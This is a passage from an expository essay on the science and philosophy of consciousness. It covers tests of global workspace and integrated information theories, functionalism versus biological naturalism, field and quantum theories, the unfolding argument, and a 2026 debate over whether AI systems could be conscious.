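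This would affect how to read Cogitate. The prediction that activity at the back of the cortex should last as long as the picture is shown assumes that the experience also lasts that long. If someone experiences a face for only part of the 1.5 seconds, activity that lasts the whole time matches the duration of the picture better than that of the experience. It would also be less puzzling that information about orientation fades, since people might stop experiencing the direction of a face while the face is still in view.

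The surprise memory test does not settle whether people experienced the face continuously, because remembering it shows only that they saw it at some point. Asking them while the picture is showing is also a problem, because any question about the face draws attention to it and may bring it back into experience.

Gaps in experience would not automatically favour GNWT, even though its supporters already describe the workspace as updating at particular moments. They hold that an experience can continue between updates while the workspace stores its content silently, so if experience has gaps, they would have to say when silent storage comes with experience and when it does not. If researchers cannot find out, almost any pattern of activity over time could fit both theories, which is a reason to test them on something other than duration.

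### What would count as a decisive failure

Theories survive failed predictions partly because a prediction usually depends on more than the theory's core. The core of IIT is the claim that an experience is a structure of causes and effects. The prediction about gamma waves also depended on the assumption that such a structure would show up as synchrony at those frequencies. For this reason, Corcoran and colleagues distinguish a theory's core from its auxiliary parts.

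Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the core a 50% chance of being true and, if it is, gives the auxiliary assumption a 60% chance. If both are true, the prediction fails only 5% of the time, because of noise. Otherwise, it fails 80% of the time. The chance of failure if the core is true is then

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.35,

compared with 0.8 if it is false. After a failure, the probability of the core falls from 50% to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.8), or about 30%. The auxiliary assumption suffers much more: if the core is true, its probability falls from 60% to about 9%. So IIT's supporters can reasonably blame the frequency range first. But if they had been 95% sure of the auxiliary assumption beforehand, the same failure would have cut the probability of the core to about 10%.

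A decisive test therefore needs auxiliary assumptions that both sides already accept. For GNWT, researchers could repeat Cogitate and ask people to press a button as soon as each picture disappears. The button press would show that they had noticed, so inattention could not explain a missing ignition. Pressing a button should also add activity to the prefrontal cortex, which would make a missing ignition even harder to explain. If recordings from many single neurons across the agreed workspace still showed no ignition, that would be strong evidence against GNWT. Finding activity would be much weaker evidence for the theory, because the button press might have caused it.

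IIT is harder to test decisively. Suppose researchers tested its claim that silent neurons can contribute to experience by disabling some of them. If the rest of the brain fired exactly as before, the person would give the same report. Opponents would treat that report as a refutation, while supporters could say that the experience had changed without affecting the report. If disabling the neurons did alter later firing, most other theories would also allow a change in experience.

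Sleep offers a more practical test. IIT's supporters say that consciousness disappears in deep sleep and under anaesthesia because groups of cortical neurons keep falling silent together, which breaks up the integration that experience requires. Researchers could record from electrodes across the back of the cortex, wake people at different moments and ask what they had just experienced. If people often described vivid scenes after neurons throughout that region had been falling silent in this way for several minutes, IIT's supporters would have to give up either this explanation or their claim that visual experience arises there. Because people can misjudge when a dream happened, the researchers would need many awakenings and a rule, agreed in advance, for which reports to count.

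## Whether the material matters or only the organisation

People who agree that experience is physical, and who accept every result about human brains, can still disagree about whether a machine that worked like a brain would feel anything. Some may think that experience depends only on how a system's parts are organised, so neurons are only one possible way to produce it. Others may think that it also depends on what the parts are, just as digestion depends on enzymes and food.

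### One mental state in many kinds of body

Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that mental states depend on organisation rather than material. He pointed out that identity theorists have to find a physical and chemical state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and never occurs without pain. Octopuses and humans evolved their large brains separately, so he thought such a state very unlikely to exist. He suggested that these animals share a functional state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause avoidance. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" for the idea that different physical states can realise the same mental state.

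In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that this comparison groups pains loosely, so that an octopus's pain and a person's count as the same state, but groups brain states strictly. The octopus's pain may also feel quite unlike a human's, and an octopus can't describe what it feels.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) distinguishes functionalism from the narrower claim that the functions that matter are computations, which a digital computer could carry out. Many functions are not computations. The heart's function is to circulate blood, and a computer that calculates how blood flows doesn't circulate any.

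Putnam later abandoned functionalism, partly because he thought almost any object could count as running almost any program. For example, the molecules in a bucket of water might briefly go through a series of states that someone could match, one by one, to the states of a brain. Functionalists usually answer that the match must also hold for other inputs, such as a pinch, which a brain would respond to appropriately and the water would not.

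### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that silicon would support consciousness as well as neurons do is a thought experiment that Chalmers developed in 1995. Surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon device that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person behaves in the same way. The surgeons continue until no neurons remain.

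If silicon can't support experience, a person whose neurons are replaced one by one with silicon copies must lose their experience at some stage. It would be strange if replacing one particular neuron switched it off completely, so presumably it would fade. Halfway through, a ripe tomato might look dull pink to the person, who would still say and believe that it looked bright red. Chalmers finds it hard to accept that someone whose reasoning works perfectly could be so wrong about their own experience. He also imagines a switch that connects the person alternately to a neural circuit and a silicon copy. If the two produced different experiences, the tomato could change colour back and forth before the person's eyes without their noticing. He concludes that, by a law of nature, the same organisation always brings the same experience. Chalmers is a property dualist, but a physicalist can use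 the same argument.

Seth reports Block's objection that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If experience depends on the material, it would change during the operation, but the person might not notice. People blinded by brain damage sometimes insist that they can see, so sincere beliefs about experience can be badly wrong. Chalmers can answer that these people's judgement is damaged, while the judgement of the person with the silicon brain is not. But a defender of biology can say that the silicon now produces the person's beliefs, so there is no reason to expect those beliefs to reflect a loss of experience.

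Another objection is that no such device could exist. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, a gas that spreads freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. A 2023 study suggests that some neurons fire partly to prevent harmful chemicals from building up inside them. A silicon device would not produce these chemicals, so it would have to imitate their effect on firing.

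Seth thinks little follows from imagining something the laws of nature probably rule out. But if nitric oxide matters because it affects when neurons fire, it is part of the organisation that the device has to copy. This makes the copy much harder to build, but it doesn't show that the material matters for any other reason.

### Searle, and whether consciousness is like rain

The philosopher John Searle gave biological naturalism its name. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (Searle, 1984), one of his Reith Lectures for the BBC, he held that the brain's elements cause mental processes, which are also realised in the structure those elements make up. Similarly, water's molecules make it liquid, though no single molecule is liquid. Searle mocked the opposing view that running the right program is enough for a mind, since it implies that a computer built from old beer cans and powered by windmills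 would have a mind if it ran that program.

The strangeness of a material is weak evidence that it couldn't have a mind, since it also seems strange that three pounds of wet tissue should have one. Searle's better argument is that a computer simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and there is no more reason to think that one simulating a brain would be conscious.

A simulated brain would be conscious if consciousness is like arithmetic, but not if it is like rain. A computer that simulates someone adding 17 and 25 really does add them, whereas simulated rain is not rain. Some people reply that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person. Seth answers that this assumes that a simulated person can feel.

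### Seth's case from metabolism and self-maintenance

Seth uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Starting from his predictive theory, he argues that the brain predicts signals from inside the body mainly to control things such as blood pressure. He thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, whereas sights present objects in space. In his view, the most basic experience may be a shapeless feeling of being alive.

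Seth then argues that even single cells need to keep themselves alive. A cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and the membrane around them, which is called autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars but not itself. Engineers separate a computer's programs from its hardware so that the same software can run on different machines. He thinks neurons have no such separation, because the processes that carry a neuron's signals also keep it alive.

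Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation supports the view that the material matters. Ordinary computers use energy to make sure that every 1 stays a 1, which allows a program to run on another machine after the first one breaks. A brain uses so little energy that it probably can't do this. Whatever it computes may depend on the particular properties of its own tissue and be lost when that tissue dies. Engineered devices can also depend on their physical details. Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design electronic chips, and some of the results worked only when the room was at a certain temperature.

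This is a good argument that a brain is not a program that happens to run on cells, but a weaker one that experience needs metabolism. A brain under deep anaesthesia is still alive and rebuilding itself, so metabolism can't be sufficient for experience, as Seth accepts. To show that it is necessary, he relies on the claim that a cell's self-maintenance and the brain's predictions both minimise "free energy", and may in some physical sense be the same process. He acknowledges that researchers still dispute this. Without that claim, a robot that predicted and regulated the state of its own batteries and joints might have what matters for experience without being alive.

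### Block's question about what lies beneath the computation

Block thinks people have accepted computational functionalism too quickly. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), he distinguishes a computational role from the mechanism that fills it. An AND gate, which gives an output only when both inputs are on, can be made of transistors or water pipes. Both versions perform the same computation but differ in what Block calls subcomputational ways, and he asks whether such differences matter for consciousness.

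His main candidate is the chemical half of the brain's electrochemical signalling. Comb jellies, which belong to one of the oldest branches of the animal family tree, rely largely on electrical signalling, whereas all the animals that seem likely to be conscious, from insects to mammals, use chemical synapses extensively. This is some evidence that chemical signalling matters, but chemical synapses also make learning easier, so they may only have allowed animals to do more complicated computing.

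According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about the paper, Block accepts that electrical synapses can also inhibit other cells, and says a breakthrough is needed to explain why biology would matter. SelfAwarePatterns and Hakwan Lau both object that Block offers no mechanism. Anything a chemical does inside a cell is also a causal role at a lower level, which another material might fill.

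The question still matters because people who judge by computational roles will regard a sophisticated AI system as a better candidate for consciousness than a bee, while those who judge by biological mechanisms will favour the bee.

### What a brain in a vat would need

Some philosophers think even a whole living brain is not enough for consciousness. Block, by contrast, has argued that if the right brain state occurred in a brain with no body, the experience would occur too. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, test Block's claim by asking what engineers would have to build to keep such a brain working normally.

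Keeping a brain alive in a vat would require a fluid to support it and carry away its waste, and a circulation to bring it oxygen, glucose, hormones and ions. A constant supply would not be enough, because active regions of the brain need more blood within seconds. Much of the brain's activity also starts spontaneously, so no outside controller could predict what to deliver. The brain and the vat would have to regulate each other.

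The brain also needs realistic input. The signals from the eyes depend on where the brain has just moved them, and no computer could store the right signals for every movement the brain might make. Thompson and Cosmelli think the best and probably the only solution is to give the brain real sense organs and muscles that it can control, which would turn the vat into a body.

The argument shows that a normal brain depends heavily on its body, but it is harder to settle whether the body helps produce experience or only keeps the brain working. During vivid dreams the muscles are almost completely paralysed and little sensory input reaches the brain, so experience can continue for a while without much exchange with the world. Thompson and Cosmelli would answer that a sleeping brain still regulates a living body, and that this explains why there is a conscious creature at all. They compare an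 isolated brain to an isolated stomach, which may go through all its usual movements without digesting anything.

Their view also differs from Seth's. They say that the substitute body can be made of different material from ours, as long as its functional organisation is similar enough. Someone could therefore hold that consciousness requires a body and still be a functionalist.

### The brain's electromagnetic field

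Another possibility is that experience depends on a particular physical medium inside the brain. Most neuroscientists treat the brain's electric and magnetic fields as a by-product of neurons' currents, but Johnjoe McFadden and other field theorists think that these fields are conscious. Neurons are separate cells, but their fields combine into a single field, which might explain why experience is unified. Synchronised firing, which often accompanies awareness, also strengthens this field. The combined field of N neurons is proportional to N when they fire in step, but grows only as √N when they fire at random moments, so 10,000 neurons produce a field about 100 times stronger when they fire together.

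In *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don't Think, About Consciousness*, Kitchener and Hales (2022) point out that everything in the brain above the scale of the atomic nucleus, including its chemistry, is electromagnetic. They therefore think neuroscientists should look for an explanation of experience in electromagnetism. But they also say that their proposal does not invalidate any existing theory. Since other organs, such as the pancreas, are electromagnetic too, the proposal predicts nothing new until someone specifies which fields are conscious.

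Theories like McFadden's predict that disturbing the brain's electromagnetic field should affect perception even when the connections between neurons are intact. In 1951 Karl Lashley and colleagues tested an earlier theory of this type by laying gold foil on a monkey's visual cortex, which should have short-circuited the currents there. The monkey could still recognise shapes. Field theorists can reply that the foil left smaller fields deeper in the tissue undisturbed.

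Electric fields have some influence on neurons. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou, Koch and colleagues found in slices of rat cortex that fields weak enough to change a neuron's voltage by less than half a thousandth of a volt could alter when it fired. Ordinary neurophysiology can easily include this effect. To show that the field itself is conscious, researchers would have to change the field, leave every neuron's firing the same, and find that the experience had changed. But the person's report would stay the same, because neurons control the muscles of speech.

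Seth discusses a related proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, maintain strong electric fields across their membranes, and Lane thinks these fields are a basis for feeling. He predicts that anaesthetics remove consciousness by disrupting mitochondria, whereas most neuroscientists think they act mainly on channels in the neuron's outer membrane. Experiments could examine this difference.

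### Penrose and Hameroff's quantum theory

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff locate consciousness in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and transport materials. Penrose starts from Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. He argues that mathematicians can see such truths, so their minds must do something that no computer can. Most logicians reject this argument, because mathematicians can't be certain that their own reasoning is consistent.

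Penrose looked for the missing ingredient in the quantum combinations of states known as superpositions. He proposed that gravity ends a superposition of matter in two places, after a time of roughly

τ = ħ / E,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements. On the theory, tubulin proteins enter a shared superposition, and each time it ends there is a moment of experience. For moments lasting 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves at 40 cycles per second, E would be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

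The main objection is that contact with the surroundings would destroy the superposition much sooner, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, roughly 250 billion times too short. Hameroff and colleagues replied that he had calculated the wrong kind of superposition. Their own estimate was 10 to 100 microseconds, and they suggested that ordered water around the microtubules might extend this to the milliseconds they needed.

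Hameroff and Penrose later proposed that the basic events are much shorter, at around a ten-millionth of a second, and that slower brain rhythms arise from them. Shorter events make decoherence less of a problem, but they require far more tubulin to stay in superposition together, because by Penrose's formula an event 250,000 times shorter requires E to be 250,000 times larger.

Unlike ordinary neurophysiology, the theory predicts that superpositions survive in warm brain tissue and that anaesthetics work by acting on microtubules. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, before exposing them to isoflurane. The rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex of turning themselves upright. But stabilising microtubules also affects transport inside neurons, so it may change how neurons signal for reasons unrelated to quantum physics.

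In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues measured how far the energy from absorbed light travels along microtubules outside a living cell. It travelled about 6.6 nanometres, and two anaesthetics reduced the distance. This shows that anaesthetics can affect microtubules. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of a single tubulin unit, and the theory requires vast numbers of units to act together.

A test of the underlying physics has been less favourable. In 2021 researchers at a laboratory under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain looked for the faint radiation that particles should emit if gravity ends superpositions. They saw too little for the simplest version of the idea to be right. Penrose's own version may not involve any such radiation, so this result does not rule it out. Nobody has yet observed a superposition in a living brain that lasts as long as the theory requires, and until someone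 does there is little reason to accept the theory.

### Unfolding a network

Integrated information theory (IIT), which is neither functionalist nor biological, holds that experience depends on a system's physical structure of causes and effects, so two machines that behave identically can differ in consciousness. In their 2019 "unfolding argument", Adrien Doerig and colleagues claimed that no experiment could support a theory of this kind.

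A recurrent network is one in which signals can return to where they came from. If s is the network's state and x its input, then at each step

s₁ = f(s₀, x₁), s₂ = f(s₁, x₂), s₃ = f(s₂, x₃),

and so on. An engineer can build a separate copy of the network for each step. The first copy passes its result to the second, the second passes its result to the third, and nothing ever goes back. For any fixed number of steps, this feedforward network gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

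Two units that copy each other, as in the earlier example of how to calculate Φ, have a Φ above zero. Unfolding them for three steps takes six units, which together have a Φ of zero. Unfolding one second of a brain's activity, at one step per millisecond, would take a thousand times as many neurons as the brain has. Nobody will build such a network, but the argument depends only on its being possible.

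Suppose someone's brain and its unfolded version both say "I see a red tomato". Supporters of IIT believe only the first. Doerig and colleagues point out that experiments on consciousness rely on what people report or do, and here the reports are identical. They conclude that IIT is either false or beyond scientific testing, and that the same is true of recurrent processing theory for a similar reason.

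Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues reply that the argument assumes only inputs and outputs count, when scientists can also look inside both systems and see that they differ. This is true, but it doesn't show which differences matter for experience. Others argue that a conscious person knows first-hand that they are conscious. Doerig and two colleagues answered in 2022 that the unfolded system would say the same thing about itself.

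The stronger reply is that the unfolding argument threatens almost every theory except behaviourism. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible answer to every possible conversation of a certain length. Most functionalists deny that it thinks, because it only looks up answers, so they too distinguish between systems with identical outputs. In 2021 Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel reached a similar but more general conclusion. They argued that if a theory's predictions can change while reports stay the same, some system already contradicts the theory, and that if its predictions can never vary independently of reports, nothing can contradict it.

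The argument limits what we can conclude from tests of IIT in people about systems built differently, but IIT can still be tested in people. Human brains are recurrent and people's reports are reasonably trustworthy, so Cogitate could test a prediction about synchrony made by IIT's supporters, and the prediction failed.

### The 2026 exchange about AI

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, apply the same reasoning to biological naturalism. They divide it into two types:

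- Type A: a machine could process information exactly as a brain does, but only the biological version would be conscious.
- Type B: biology makes possible some kinds of information processing that no machine can achieve, and consciousness depends on these.

They argue that nobody could ever find evidence for Type A. If a chip replaced part of a patient's brain and processed information in the same way, the patient would pass every test as before, and a Type A theorist would have to doubt all the results.

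Type B is testable, but its supporters must identify a feature that only biology can have and show that consciousness changes when that feature does. Klatzmann and Doerig think nobody has done both for the same feature. For example, experiments link consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the same. Brains also vary continuously while digital computers work in steps, but this need not matter, since weather is continuous and chaotic too and computers still capture how hurricanes form.

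The case against Type A is persuasive about what experiments can show, but it also affects functionalists. If the patient would give the same reports whether or not experience had survived, those reports can't be evidence that it has. Believing the patient means assuming that reports remain trustworthy when the material changes.

In October 2026 three prominent researchers, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), published *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* in *Nature*. In a reply posted on 1 December, *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) quotes their conclusion that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it becomes. The *Nature* article draws on the difference between intelligence and consciousness, doubts about computational functionalism, and theories in which the material matters.

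The views of Seth, Block and Tononi would each count against consciousness in today's computers, but they don't all support one another. Seth ties consciousness to life, and Block suspects that it depends on something in the brain's electrochemistry. Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) concerns physical causes and effects, whatever the material. Under IIT, a chip whose physical connections resembled the brain's could be conscious without being alive, which would be impossible if Seth is right.

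Fleming disputes the first argument. He says the *Nature* article defines intelligence so broadly that it covers anything a system does. Researchers have learned about human consciousness by studying functions such as self-monitoring and making information widely available in the brain. Under this definition, the same functions in an AI system would count only as more intelligence. He thinks this rules out AI consciousness by argument rather than experiment. He and the philosopher Nick Shea think it is an empirical question whether these functions need biology. They find it arbitrary to suspect that consciousness needs biology but planning and imagination do not.

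Fleming has a point about the definition, but Seth and colleagues could reply that a function is evidence of consciousness in a person partly because the person is otherwise like us. A language model has learned from vast amounts of human writing about experience, so it would talk about feelings whether or not it had any. Fleming agrees that fluent language misleads people about current chatbots. He compares the impression they give to an Escher drawing, whose impossible staircase disappears when someone looks closely.

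### Why human brains cannot decide it

Researchers test their theories on human adults, in whom the organisation and the material always occur together. Anaesthetising someone, flashing a masked picture or stimulating the cortex changes what neurons do, but the neurons remain living cells. A functionalist and a biological naturalist therefore expect the same results, so the results give little or no evidence for one view over the other.

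Gamez describes the same problem for the materials within the brain. When a neuron fires, its chemistry, its electromagnetic field and the local blood supply change together. Timing can exclude some of these. The blood oxygen changes that fMRI detects peak several seconds after a person reports an experience, so they can't have caused the report. When changes happen at the same time, Gamez suggests choosing the material in which the pattern is strongest. If a pattern had strength 7 in the neurons and 8 in the field, he would choose the field. He adopts this rule for convenience and admits it goes beyond the evidence.

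Brain implants may eventually help test whether consciousness depends on the brain's material or only on its organisation. In 2021 researchers reported that a blind person with 96 electrodes in the visual cortex saw simple patterns of light, but the electrodes stimulated living neurons rather than replacing them. A more informative experiment would replace the damaged visual cortex on one side with a chip, so that the patient could compare what they saw on the left and right.

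Suppose the chip responded to light as accurately as living cortex, but the patient said that half the room looked dark, even with better chips. That would be some evidence that biology matters, though a functionalist could say that the chip still lacked part of the right organisation. If the patient said that both halves looked the same, functionalists would count this as a success. A biological naturalist of Type A could still answer that the chip had produced the patient's report without the experience.
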